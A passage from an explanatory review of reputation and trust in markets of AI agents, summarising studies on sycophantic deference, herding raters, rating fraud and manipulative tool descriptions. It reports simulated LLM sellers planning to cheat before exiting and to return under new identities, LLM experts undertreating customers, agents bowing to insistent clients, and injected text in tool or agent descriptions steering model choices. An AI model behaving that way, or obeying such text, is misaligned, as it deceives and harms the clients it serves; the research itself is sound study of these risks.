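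Operators respond to ratings, and this can make deference worse. In the earlier example, an operator whose clients reward agreement can raise its agent's score from 0.57 to 0.78 by making the agent defer half the time. An operator that cares about its reputation has more reason to do this than one that ignores its ratings. So even when the eight preconditions hold, reputation improves advice only if better advice earns higher ratings.

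### When a good name is worth cashing in

An operator with an excellent record may gain more by exploiting it than by keeping it. Jøsang and Ismail describe how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, partly from rating each other and partly from earlier honest sales.

Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, analyse this temptation mathematically. In their model, an agent's reputation has a level (how good its ratings are) and a maturity (how much evidence supports them), and both attract business. In each period the agent either works honestly for a fee or takes part of the money entrusted to it and starts again from a worse position. Leaving aside the cost of doing the work well and of locking up a deposit, cheating pays more in the current period when

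(θ − s)V − R > fV.

Here V is the value of the business entrusted to the agent, θ is the share the agent could take, s is the share it would forfeit from a deposit, R is the cost of starting again and f is the agent's fee.

Suppose a purchasing agent earns a 5% fee, could take 60% of the money it handles, and would need $2,000 to start again after cheating. With $1,000 of orders a month and no deposit, cheating would lose money. With $10,000 of orders, it would earn $4,000 after the cost of starting again, compared with $500 in fees. Cheating would earn more than the fee once orders exceeded about $3,600 a month. A better reputation brings more orders, so it makes cheating more profitable. At $10,000 a month, a deposit worth 35% of the orders would remove the immediate advantage.

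This comparison covers a single month. An honest agent also keeps its future business, which may be worth more than the stolen money if rebuilding a reputation is slow. If an agent can easily get a new name that clients soon trust, it loses little future business by stealing. Deposits also make honest work more expensive and can reduce the effort an agent puts into it.

Gatta and colleagues distinguish an agent's protocol identity from its economic identity. ERC-8004 provides only protocol identity, because it doesn't tie an agent's identifier to a person or company that would bear the consequences of misconduct. A client could therefore read an agent's full history without knowing who would pay for a bad order.

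In the model, better service always earns better ratings. Deference can make this untrue, and then even an operator who would never steal and wants to protect its reputation has a reason to give worse advice.

### Separate scores for separate conditions

A marketplace could keep several scores for each agent if a single score hides too much. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, propose a separate "reputation card" for each type of work, with more weight given to rigorously verified results. In their example, one agent has completed 500 debugging jobs with 92% success according to automated tests, and another has completed 30 security audits with 85% success according to expert review. For a new security audit, the marketplace would ignore the debugging jobs and favour the second agent. The researchers haven't yet tested this design.

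Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, measured how much scoring agents separately for each app could improve results. They used published results of 14 agents on 168 tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday apps such as payments and music. Sending every task to the agent with the best overall record gave an average score of 0.743. Choosing the best agent for each app raised it to 0.784, a gain of 0.041. On a harder set of tasks, the gain was only 0.010.

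Even these small gains may be overstated, because Xia and Wang picked the best agent for each app using the same results they used to measure the gain. The gain therefore couldn't be negative, and some of it may be luck. They expect separate scores to help more when agents are more specialised.

Splitting a record leaves less evidence for each score. One solution is to borrow evidence from related skills. With two skills, the borrowed score is

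(n₁x₁ + βn₂x₂) / (n₁ + βn₂),

where n₁ and x₁ are the number of jobs and the average result for the skill in question, n₂ and x₂ are the same for the related skill, and β sets how much the related skill counts. In simulations with specialised agents and one job per skill, borrowing reduced the loss from choosing the wrong agent by about 40%.

Borrowing also creates a weakness. If an agent has no jobs in the skill being rated, n₁ is zero and βn₂ cancels, which leaves x₂. A single perfect result on an easy skill then gives the agent a perfect score on a hard one. When Xia and Wang added such an agent to the AppWorld data, it took over the phone tasks, and the loss compared with choosing the best agent rose from 0 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. Limiting the number of easy jobs or lowering β doesn't help, because n₂ and β both cancel.

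Their most effective defence was to borrow nothing for an agent that had never attempted the skill. An attacker could get around this by attempting the skill once and failing, but it then had to do 64 easy jobs perfectly to take over. After two or more failures, 64 such jobs were not enough.

A marketplace could apply the same idea to pressure by scoring agents separately for neutral and insistent clients. In the earlier example of 90 neutral clients and 10 insistent ones, the expected scores on checked outcomes would be 0.84 and 0.58 instead of a single 0.82. The rule against borrowing would be essential, because without it an agent could earn a perfect record with neutral clients and present it to insistent ones.

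Pressure is harder to record than the name of an app. A client is unlikely to report having been insistent, so the marketplace would have to read the conversation, which raises privacy problems. Classifying conversations automatically seems feasible, since language models in *Conduct Under Pressure* closely matched Parikh's own labels of whether a model had held its position (κ of 0.84 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement). The marketplace's labels should describe what the client did, such as attributing a claim to an expert or repeating an objection, rather than the expertise the client claimed, which seems to matter little. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that reputation could reflect how an agent works as well as the result, and a record of when the agent changed its recommendation would fit that approach.

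Evidence about insistent clients would also build up slowly. An agent that is right 60% of the time has about a 17% chance of getting at least eight out of ten jobs right, so ten insistent clients are too few to expose it. Parikh found that models usually respond to the same scene in the same way, which suggests that standard test scenes would need fewer trials, but only for the kinds of pressure they contain.

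Separate scores for neutral and insistent clients would need checked outcomes even more than a single score does. Xia and Wang studied only tasks whose results a program can verify, and excluded services such as writing, for which the only evidence may be a client's opinion. If clients in the example rated agreement instead of results, the agent would score 0.57 with its neutral clients and 0.92 with its insistent ones, whose lean it always repeats. An insistent manager who saw the separate scores would then trust the agent even more than one who saw only the average.

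## AI agents as raters and as customers

A reputation system also depends on raters reporting their own experience instead of repeating the displayed score, and on customers avoiding sellers with bad records. When agents hire other agents, language models may fill both roles. For example, the office manager's agent might hire a translation agent because of its score and rate it afterwards.

### Raters that can see the score

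Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, tested whether models follow the crowd when they make recommendations. They adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs and some could see how often others had downloaded each one. Their version used 48 AI-generated songs, and the agents received only the titles and lyrics. Each agent had an invented age, country and taste in music. It picked four titles, read the lyrics and decided whether to recommend each song.

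The researchers ran each of 13 models through 17 separate "worlds", all of which started with no recommendations:

- In one independent world, 1,440 agents chose without seeing any counts.
- In eight weak-influence worlds, 720 agents each saw how many recommendations every song had received so far, with the songs in random order.
- In eight strong-influence worlds, another 720 agents each saw the same kind of counts, with the songs ranked by them.

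This makes 168,480 agents in total. The independent world shows what a model's agents recommend when they judge alone. The parallel worlds show how much a song's success depends on chance, because if the hits differ between worlds with the same model and songs, the early recommendations must have caused the difference.

To measure how far each world departed from independent judgement, the researchers used the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

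D = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is song i's share of all recommendations in a world with counts, and qᵢ is its share in the independent world. D is zero when the shares are identical. Suppose four suppliers each get 25% of recommendations from agents that judge alone. If visible counts raise one supplier to 40% and lower the others to 20% each, D is 0.05 (using natural logarithms). If they raise it to 70% and lower the others to 10% each, the supplier's gain is three times as large, and D is 0.45, about eight times as large.

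On average, the models' divergence was about nine times the human benchmark when agents saw counts and four times when the songs were also ranked. As the example shows, this doesn't mean that counts changed nine times as many recommendations. The ratio was lower with ranking because people herded much more. The models' average divergence also rose, so the human figure must have more than doubled.

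The first 30 agents' recommendations often predicted a song's later success better than the song's appeal in the independent world did. The table shows how strongly each correlated with later success, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

| | Counts: independent appeal | Counts: first 30 agents | Ranked: independent appeal | Ranked: first 30 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in Music Lab | 0.740 | 0.316 | 0.557 | 0.723 |
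| GPT-5 | 0.885 | 0.823 | 0.815 | 0.889 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.741 | 0.947 | 0.779 | 0.858 |
| GPT-4o | 0.666 | 0.765 | 0.673 | 0.792 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.305 | 0.792 | 0.118 | 0.998 |

Early and late agents have the same preferences because they run on the same model, so their recommendations would correlate somewhat even without herding. The gap between the columns is therefore more informative than the high correlations. For Gemma 3 4B with ranked songs, the first 30 agents almost completely determined the outcome, and the songs' appeal hardly mattered.

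More capable models herded less. With ranked songs, GPT-5 diverged about as much as people did, and Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as much. Across the 13 models, divergence fell as scores on a general capability index rose. The correlation was strong with ranking (ρ = −0.85) but weaker with counts alone (ρ = −0.55), where it narrowly missed statistical significance. Current models score higher on the index, so they may herd less, but the experiment didn't test them.

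The comparison with people is only qualitative because the two groups did different tasks. People listened to songs, tried as many as they liked and downloaded them for themselves, while agents read lyrics, always assessed four songs and recommended them to others. When the songs weren't ranked, people saw them in a grid and agents saw a list. A direct comparison would need people to do the agents' task. The gap in herding between agents and people may also be larger than it appears. People favoured songs near the top of a list even when the order was random, while most models did not, so some of the human herding with ranked songs may have come from people starting at the top.

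Herding would matter less if later raters corrected early mistakes. To test this, Hashemi and colleagues split each world's history in half and checked whether the second half matched the independent ranking more closely. It did in 15 of 16 worlds with human raters, but among models the changes went in both directions and averaged close to zero with ranked songs. Even models that herded less did not reliably correct themselves, although they had less to correct. A longer experiment might have found more correction.

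Following the crowd isn't necessarily a mistake when choosing songs, since there is no right answer and popularity may be a sensible guide to what to read first. It does more harm in ratings, because a rating is useful only if it adds information to the earlier ones. Agents in the experiment could recommend only the songs they had picked, much as a good translation agent in a marketplace gets no ratings if nobody hires it. Herding decreased when agents could assess 12 songs instead of four.

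### Customers that keep paying dishonest sellers

Even honest ratings don't discipline sellers unless customers act on them. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, tested this in a market for expert services, such as car repairs, where the seller knows better than the customer what the customer needs. Each market had four experts and four customers, all run by OpenAI's GPT-5.1. In its basic form, a round worked as follows:

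1. Each expert posts a price for a small treatment and a price for a large one.
2. Each customer has a problem that is equally likely to be small or large, without knowing which. The customer picks an expert or stays out of the market and earns $1.60.
3. The expert learns what the problem is, then chooses a treatment and which of the two prices to charge. The small treatment costs the expert $2 and fixes only small problems. The large one costs $6 and fixes both.
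4. The customer gains $10 if the treatment works and nothing if it doesn't, and pays either way.

A selfish expert does best by always giving the small treatment and charging the higher price. A customer who expects this gains $5 on average before paying, so accepting the offer is better than staying out only if the higher price is at most $3.40.

The longer markets lasted 16 rounds. In half of them, customers could recognise each expert from one round to the next and remember how earlier visits had turned out. In the other half, the experts' labels changed every round. There were no public ratings, so the experiment tests whether customers act on their own bad experiences.

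Experts told to maximise their own earnings undertreated every customer with a large problem, whether or not customers could recognise the experts. Customers stayed out of the market at first but entered once prices fell. Those who could recognise experts paid $4.10 on average. At that price, a visit was worth about $0.90, less than the $1.60 they would have received by staying out. Experts with no stated goal undertreated 99.8% of large problems when customers couldn't recognise the experts and 86.7% when they could.

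Private reputation doesn't work much better among people. In an earlier human experiment with almost the same rules, recognition lowered undertreatment from 73% to 64% and overcharging from 79% to 62%, so most of the fraud remained.

Erlei and Meub also report that customers of selfish experts earned less when they could recognise the experts ($55 per market) than when they couldn't ($160). Reputation can't explain most of this gap. Experts cheated almost everyone in both conditions and charged similar prices, so customers' earnings depended mainly on how often their problems happened to be small. The reported figures are consistent only if about 70% of problems were small in one set of markets and about half in the other. The fraud rates are better evidence about the effect of reputation.

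The customers' behaviour looks like poor strategy rather than deference. They judged offers by price and ignored the incentives those prices gave the experts. They saw only prices and their own past results, and the experts offered no opinions or excuses for them to defer to.

A one-round version with verifiable treatments shows this. Experts had to charge the price of the treatment they gave, and those with no stated goal set prices of about $4 for the small treatment and $7 for the large one. Their profit was $2 on the small treatment and $1 on the large one, so they had a reason to always give the small one. That made the offer worth only $1 to customers, but all of them accepted it.

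Failing to punish an expert can be rational. If everyone knows which round is the last, a selfish expert will cheat in that round whatever customers do. The expert then has no reputation to protect in the round before, and the same is true of each earlier round, back to the first. But a customer who reasoned this way would have refused to pay more than $3.40.

Deference could make the problem worse in a real marketplace, where a seller can explain away a bad result and a compliant customer agent might accept the explanation. This experiment didn't test that, and it used only one model. The experts' instructions did change their behaviour, and experts told to care only about fairness undertreated fewer than 5% of large problems. But a customer can't see those instructions, and a dishonest operator wouldn't give them to its agent.

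### Sellers that exploit ratings

Sellers may also learn when a good reputation is no longer worth protecting. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, simulated an online shop in which GPT-4o ran both buyers and sellers. Sellers chose each product's quality. Buyers discovered it only after purchase, then gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Prices were fixed so that a seller earned $4 on a high-quality product advertised honestly and $6 on a low-quality product advertised as high-quality.

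Before sellers acted, the researchers questioned them about their plans. In five runs, every seller intended to cheat shortly before leaving the market. About 63% of the answers included a plan to return under a new identity after getting a bad reputation, and 43% included a plan to exploit the early rounds, before ratings became visible. Asking about a loophole may suggest it to the model, so these figures probably overstate what sellers would have planned unprompted. In trading, about 46 of 357 sales per run (13%) were counterfeit.

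The researchers then let sellers back their claims with a deposit, called a warrant. A seller who advertised a product as high-quality could put down $8, and a buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the deposit if it was false. A seller who cheats on a warranted product earns $6 if nobody challenges the claim and loses $2 if someone does. If buyers challenge a share c of false claims, cheating earns an average of 6 − 8c dollars, which is less than the $4 from selling honestly once c exceeds 25%.

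Counterfeit sales fell to 14 of about 462 per run, and both buyers and sellers did better overall. But the deposits had little clear effect on cheating during a simulated price war, when there were 8.0 counterfeit sales per run with them and 9.8 without. They also require that buyers can prove a claim was false. That is easy in a simulation that reveals every product's quality, but harder for an office manager who suspects that an agent recommended a supplier just to please them.

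### False ratings on ERC-8004

Real ratings of agents currently have a more basic problem, which is that one party can post reviews from many accounts. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, the first study of the ERC-8004 registries to cover several blockchains, examines every feedback record on three of them from launch in early 2026 to May 13. The researchers traced which account first sent money to each reviewer's account, and flagged reviewers as Sybil identities if the trail led back to the same source.

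| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid feedback after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of one record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The largest groups with shared funding behaved like automated campaigns, moving from agent to agent and leaving the same scores and labels. Shared funding alone doesn't prove fraud, since a company might fund many honest agents from one account, and customers of the same cryptocurrency exchange can share a source.

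The registry makes such campaigns easy. Its only safeguard against self-promotion is a rule that an agent's owner or operator can't rate it, which they can get around by opening another account. Raters don't have to show that they used the agent, and between 98.7% and 100% of records, depending on the blockchain, included no proof of payment or link to a task. Many of the registered agents probably couldn't have done any work, since only 3% to 15% had a valid registration file that listed a service.

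The registry's built-in summary is also easy to distort, because it takes a plain average and puts almost no limit on the size of a rating. To move the average of n ratings from m to a target τ, an attacker submits a single rating of

(n + 1)τ − nm.

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent this, but most agents have so few ratings that one perfect score would still lift the typical agent to 90. Submitting that score on Base costs about a quarter of a cent, while the typical agent had received $0.70 in payments. False feedback didn't always raise scores. Among agents that kept some valid ratings, removing the flagged ones typically lowered scores by 11 points on Ethereum but raised them by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

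ERC-8004's designers expected other services to filter reviewers and calculate better scores than the raw average. However, those services must rely on records that rarely show whether any job took place. The standard's third registry, for independent checks of agents' work, had no confirmed deployment on these blockchains during the study.

This is fraud rather than sycophancy, and the lack of verification made it easy. There is no evidence in the data that reviewers were deferring to anyone, and a simple script could have written most of the ratings, so a less deferential model would not fix the problem.

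Raters that follow the crowd would make this worse, though. Suppose an agent deserves a good rating for 60% of its jobs, and its operator buys ten fake good ratings on Base for less than three cents. Under the Beta formula, the agent's score starts at 0.92. If later raters report their own experience, the score falls to about 0.63 after 100 jobs and continues toward 0.60. Now suppose that each rater has a 50% chance of ignoring its own experience and copying the majority. Because the majority starts out good, raters then give good ratings 80% of the time, and the score settles near 0.80 however many jobs follow. If a rival had bought ten bad ratings instead, the same agent's score would settle near 0.30.

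A milder form of copying only delays the correction. If a copying rater gives a good rating with a probability equal to the current score, the score eventually approaches 0.60, but it takes about 1,050 honest customers instead of 100 to bring it down to 0.63. Removing the fake ratings later would not fully repair the score, because the ratings that copied them came from real customers and would pass a check for Sybil identities.

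### Penalties based on complaints

A marketplace that can't check sellers' claims can still count complaints. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, designed a penalty for this situation and tested it in a simulated market where language models write product listings and often invent features. After each round, a seller's reputation recovers slightly and then falls by

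c(1 + λr) · max(0, D − τ).

Here D is the share of customers who complain, r is the seller's current reputation from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall severity of the penalty. The threshold τ allows for complaints that satisfied customers make by mistake. The platform can use the sellers with the fewest complaints to estimate how common these mistakes are, provided honest sellers are the largest group. The term λ makes the penalty harsher for trusted sellers because customers are less likely to question what they say. The researchers set λ to 3.6, which makes the penalty for the same excess of complaints 4.6 times as large for a top-rated seller as for one with no reputation. That value depends on an assumption about how trust reduces complaints, since a platform can't see which customers were misled.

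Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 96% under a Beta reputation system, 91% under a strong penalty without a threshold, and 89% when the researchers removed the threshold from their own rule. The penalty also protected buyers by reducing the sales of sellers that lied.

Reputation alone barely changed how much the sellers lied. They became more honest only when they also received a note, each time their reputation fell, to reconsider their recent changes. When the lesson stayed in memory, the share of added claims that were false fell by 57 to 62 percentage points for two open models and by 17 to 34 for two commercial ones. This supports Hu, Rong and Van Kleek's doubt that today's agents respond to reputation as people do, but it also suggests that an operator can make them respond.

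The design is less suited to sycophantic advice because it needs misled customers to complain. Suppose satisfied customers complain by mistake 5% of the time and the threshold is 7.5%. If an agent misleads a share f of its clients, and misled clients complain with probability k, the complaint rate is kf + 0.05(1 − f). It stays within the threshold as long as

f ≤ 0.025/(k − 0.05).

If 30% of misled clients complain, the agent can mislead 10% of its clients without a penalty. If 10% complain, it can mislead half of them, and if 7.5% complain, all of them. The complaint rate may be low for sycophantic advice, which gives clients little cause to complain. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their rule fails when complaints from misled clients are hard to distinguish from mistaken complaints, and that the remedy is a better complaint signal.

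### Ratings based on payments

Another approach is to study whom customers pay instead of what they say. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses 66 million payments between agents and online services, worth $6.1 million in total. The researchers work at Circle, which issues the digital dollar used in most of these payments.

Anduin follows payments outwards from services the buyer already uses. Counting payments would not help, because a fraudster can pay itself from many accounts and get the money back. Suppose the office manager's agent regularly pays a translation service, and other customers of that service also pay a proofreading service. Anduin then recommends the proofreader, with a score that depends on how much money links it to the manager's agent. To promote its own service, a fraudster must create fake customers that pay the translation service, and it doesn't get that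 money back.

The researchers prove that a fraudulent service's score can't exceed the amount its operator has paid to honest services, however many identities the operator creates. They assume that the operator doesn't control any service the buyer already pays and that no honest customer has paid the fraudulent service.

The test of Anduin covered 813 buyers that later paid a service they had not used before. Ranking first in the recommendations to all of them would cost a fraudster $8,259 with Anduin's best version, equal to 20% of what those buyers had spent. It would cost $358 with collaborative filtering, a common method that counts shared customers. Each method's top recommendation was the service the buyer paid next about 23% of the time. Anduin gives weaker protection against less ambitious attacks. Getting into every buyer's top 25 would cost $554, and ranking first for the single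 largest buyer would cost $291, about 2% of that buyer's spending. Buyers with no payment history get no recommendations.

Anduin makes popularity expensive to fake, but it doesn't measure quality. It was tested on predicting which service a buyer would pay next, not whether that service did good work. Repeat payments are good evidence of quality only if customers leave when they get bad service. The customers in Erlei and Meub's market kept paying experts that cheated them, and a payment-based rating would have counted those payments in the experts' favour.

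## Trust based on what agents and sellers say about themselves

A buyer can't use ratings or payments to judge an agent that has no record yet, so it has to start with the agent's description of itself. Suppose the office manager's agent needs another agent to translate a Finnish supplier's contract. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how it could find one:

1. The translation agent's operator publishes an AgentCard, including a short description in ordinary language, at a standard web address.
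2. The manager's agent fetches this card and others from a registry.
3. Its language model reads the descriptions as part of its input, picks the agent that seems to fit the task best and sends it the work.

None of these steps checks whether the description is true. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) adds that even a correctly signed card can contain text meant to influence the model that reads it.

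A deferential agent may give too much weight to unverified text in a card it reads. An operator also can't honestly promise independent advice in its own agent's card if that agent gives in under pressure.

### How much wording changes the choice

Most experiments on descriptions use tools, the software functions that a model can call, because providers write tool descriptions too. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models two copies of the same tool and edited the description of one. A model could use both copies. The table shows how often two of the models used each copy correctly.

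| Added to one description | GPT-4.1: edited copy | GPT-4.1: original | Qwen2.5 7B: edited copy | Qwen2.5 7B: original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim to be the most effective | 79.5% | 18.0% | 58.1% | 18.2% |
| Request to be used | 71.5% | 23.6% | 49.8% | 25.4% |
| Both | 78.3% | 10.5% | 66.9% | 8.5% |

With both the claim and the request added, the models used the edited copy more than seven times as often as the original. This ratio overstates the effect of the request. For GPT-4.1, adding the request to the claim didn't increase use of the edited copy, but the ratio rose from 4.4 to 7.5 because the model used the original less. A request is also closer to an instruction than to a claim, so a model that complies may be obeying text it shouldn't obey. But the unsupported claim had a large effect by itself.

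Choosing between identical tools does no harm. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026; not the Wang who wrote the audit test) tested whether praise can also hide a real difference between tools. Wang gave two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, a request and two tools, one of which they had to call. Wang added praise to one tool's description and used a script to confirm that the praise contained no numbers, units or words about capabilities.

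With four kinds of praise combined, nano picked the praised tool in 96% of trials, up from 53%, and mini picked it in 90%, up from 47%. A checkable specification, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, helped a tool only about as much as one superlative did.

In some trials, the praised tool couldn't do the job. If it lacked a language or region that the task needed, neither model ever picked it. But when one of its numerical limits was too low for the task, praise often led the models to pick it anyway. The table shows how often the models picked the tool that could do the job.

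| Model | How the limits appeared | No praise | Praise on the unsuitable tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | In the text | 84% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | In separate fields | 88% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | In the text | 100% | 79% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | In separate fields | 100% | 75% |

Nano did worst when it had to convert units. For a 300 MB file, it picked a tool with a 5 MB limit over one with a 2 GB limit in 50% of trials without praise and 80% with it. Praise might therefore lead the manager's agent to a translator that can't handle a 40-page contract, though perhaps not to one that doesn't offer Finnish. Wang separated the two kinds of limit only after seeing the data, and mini's figures cover just two types of task, so this contrast needs a new test.

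An exploratory experiment with five models, some of them larger, found an effect in the same direction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the listing with sales language 68% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 95%, where 50% would mean no effect. These listings were also longer and hinted at extra capabilities, so praise may not explain the whole effect. A "Sponsored" label reduced the share of picks going to the listing with sales language by 26 to 34 percentage points in four of the five models. A warning in the agent's instructions that some tools were commercial partners clearly affected only Claude, by 12 points.

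Wording matters less when the options differ in other visible ways. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) used a mock online shop where AI buyers chose among eight products with different prices, ratings and reviews. When an AI seller made small changes to one product's description, that product's market share rose by an average of 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on the model acting as the buyer. The increase was statistically significant in only 25% of the experiments. It could still be worth a lot to a seller, since the average share among eight products is 12.5%.

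A tool's description can affect how often a model uses it, even when providers aren't competing. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Phi-4 called the same tool in 45%, 92% or 77% of episodes, depending on which of three descriptions it was given. For Llama 3.1 8B, the range was only 79% to 87%. An honest provider could lose work because some models call its tool less often with the description it happened to choose.

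Providers also have a reason to add praise even if they would prefer a market without it. In Wang's model, two equal tools compete for traffic, and praise multiplies a tool's odds of selection by κ. Whether or not the other provider uses praise, adding it gains a provider

(κ − 1) / (κ + 1)

of its fair share, which is half the traffic. The experiment put κ at about 23 for nano, so praise pays unless it costs more than 92% of the value of a fair share. If both providers add praise, each is back to half the traffic and has paid for nothing. The buyer's agent also learns nothing from the praise, since both descriptions contain it.

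### Defaults and social cues

A seller can also influence an agent by how a page presents its options. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, compared eight models with people in a game where players chose baskets of prizes. Players paid to reveal the hidden quantities in each basket one at a time.

People chose a certain basket 51% of the time when it was unmarked and 88% of the time when it was the default. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini chose the default every time. When the game suggested a basket at the start, people took the suggestion 37% of the time and the models took it 62% to 99%. Asking the models to reason step by step, or showing them examples of people's choices, did not remove this sensitivity.

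Following the default was sensible, however, because the default was always the basket with the most prizes. Models that accepted every default earned about 180 points per game, compared with 175 for people. GPT-4o mini earned 143 points when it had to search without a default.

The suggestions were less helpful. The game picked the suggested basket at random and revealed its largest quantity, which was true but one-sided. With these suggestions, no model averaged more than 159 points, while people averaged 172. GPT-4o had earned 171 without them. The models' readiness to follow cues probably hurt them here, though it helped when the cues were informative. Cherep and colleagues suggest sycophancy as one possible cause of this readiness but didn't test it.

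In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models that operated a grocery website through a browser. Each of 3,600 agents bought one of two similar products in each of six categories, such as milk and pasta. In one condition, the site had already selected one of the products. In another, the site labeled one as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category. The researchers varied which product was preselected or labeled, so agents that ignored these cues would have chosen that product about half the time.

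| Presentation | Chose the target product without reasoning | With high reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | About 50% | About 50% |
| Already selected | 92% | 86% |
| "Highest satisfaction" label | 96% | 98% |

On average, reasoning weakened the effect of the default and slightly strengthened that of the label, but models differed widely. With reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the default 48% of the time, down from 84% without it. GPT-5.4-mini chose the labelled product 99% of the time, up from 91%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always chose it, with or without reasoning.

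Halimeh and colleagues conclude that reasoning changes which parts of a page's design influence agents, instead of making agents more robust. But other customers' satisfaction is a fair reason to choose between two similar cartons of milk, whereas a ticked box gives little information about either, so one would expect an agent that reasons better to ignore the box more often and use the satisfaction label more often.

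The agents had no way to check the label, though, and the researchers had assigned it without regard to quality. A better test of excessive deference would be to put the label on a product that cost more or didn't meet the user's needs. In Allouah and colleagues' shop, where prices and ratings varied, models favoured products the platform endorsed and penalised those marked as sponsored. The models therefore distinguish between cues, but this protects buyers only if the platform labels products honestly.

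### Group labels and credentials

A card can also describe who an agent is, for example by naming its model family or stating that it has passed a safety audit. Soffer and colleagues' experiment with seven peers shows how such labels change the influence of a wrong answer. They scored 12 open models only on questions that each model had answered correctly alone, so every switch to the peers' answer was a new mistake.

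Groups were labelled with meaningless colours, as "AI" or "human", or by model family. The credentials described peers as "safety-aligned" or "safety-audited". The table shows how often models adopted the majority's wrong answer when they had to reply without reasoning.

| Peers who gave the wrong answer | Model adopted it |
|---|---|
| All seven, no labels | 13.3% |
| All seven, from the model's own group | 16.7% |
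| All seven, from another group | 7.6% |
| All seven with a credential, model's own status not stated | 19.6% |
| All seven without a credential, model's own status not stated | 6.2% |
| All seven with a credential, like the model | 23.5% |
| Six with a credential, like the model; one peer without it was right | 35.8% |

When colour was the only label, models followed a wrong majority of their own colour 16.4% of the time and a wrong majority of the other colour 4.2% of the time. Human peers were a partial exception, since models followed a wrong human majority about as often as an unlabelled one.

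Credentials mattered more than group membership. A credentialed majority was more persuasive whether the prompt left out the model's own status or placed the model in the group without a credential. Sharing a group with uncredentialed peers only brought conformity back towards 13.3%. This suggests the models treated the credential as evidence of reliability, regardless of their own status. But a safety audit is poor evidence about a logic puzzle, and the credential was only a sentence in the prompt that any peer could have copied.

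The most worrying result is in the last row, where models followed the wrong majority more often when a peer without the credential gave the right answer than when nobody dissented. The contrast may have drawn attention to the credential, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause. In a registry, a correct warning from an agent without a badge could therefore make other agents more likely to follow a wrong majority.

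Reasoning reduced the average effects of group labels, and they were no longer statistically significant, but Soffer and colleagues tested credentials only on models that weren't using reasoning. The models were also fairly old and had at most 72 billion parameters, so current agents may respond less to credentials.

### Asking a model how much it trusts

An operator might try to learn how easily others can influence its agent by asking the agent. Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, in *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, found that such answers are a poor guide. Their study, which they presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, paired GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3 with copies of themselves. It used 24 ways to build trust, including small talk, scripted conversations and instructions that described the other agent as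 an old collaborator. It then measured trust in three ways:

- A questionnaire designed for close human relationships asked how dependable and predictable the model found its partner, and how much faith it had in it.
- Investment games offered the model a budget of $10, $1,000 or $100,000, from which it could send money to a partner who might return some of it.
- In a persuasion test, the partner argued against the answer that the model gave by default, either to a contested question or to a comparison of two politicians.

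Three rounds of small talk made models 16 to 18 percentage points more likely to change their answers to the contested questions, even though the small talk contained no evidence about those questions. The partner always used the same argument for a given question, regardless of how the pair had built trust.

The methods that raised stated trust were generally not the ones that changed behaviour. The 15 correlations between a questionnaire score and a behavioural measure ranged from −0.54 to 0.13. Fourteen were negative, but most were small enough to be due to chance. Investment and persuasion were not positively correlated with each other either, with correlations from −0.26 to −0.04. When the stakes were high, DeepSeek invested less after most of the trust-building methods.

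The results therefore suggest that these models have no single level of trust that a questionnaire, or one game, could measure. They don't show that a model has a "real" level of trust that appears in its behaviour but not in what it says. To find out whether an agent will resist a supplier's sales pitch, the manager would need to test it with one.

### Why independence is hard to promise

An operator can advertise independent advice in good faith and still be wrong, for example if it tested the agent only on neutral questions. The steep declines in the test by Tang and colleagues showed that such a promise could mislead clients who keep objecting, even if it is accurate for those who ask once.

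An agent's claim to be independent is a claim about what it would do if the client wanted a different answer, so ordinary successful jobs provide little evidence for it. Such jobs are better evidence that an agent can translate Finnish, because that ability doesn't usually depend on which translation the client hopes to see. An agent's description of itself can't establish its independence either. Hu and Rong warn that models may imagine abilities they lack or describe themselves inconsistently under pressure.

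The promise can also become outdated. Allouah and colleagues found that when Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring products in the bottom row of the page to favouring those in the top row. An operator could make such an update without realising that the agent now chose differently, and so leave its card unchanged.

### The case for claims

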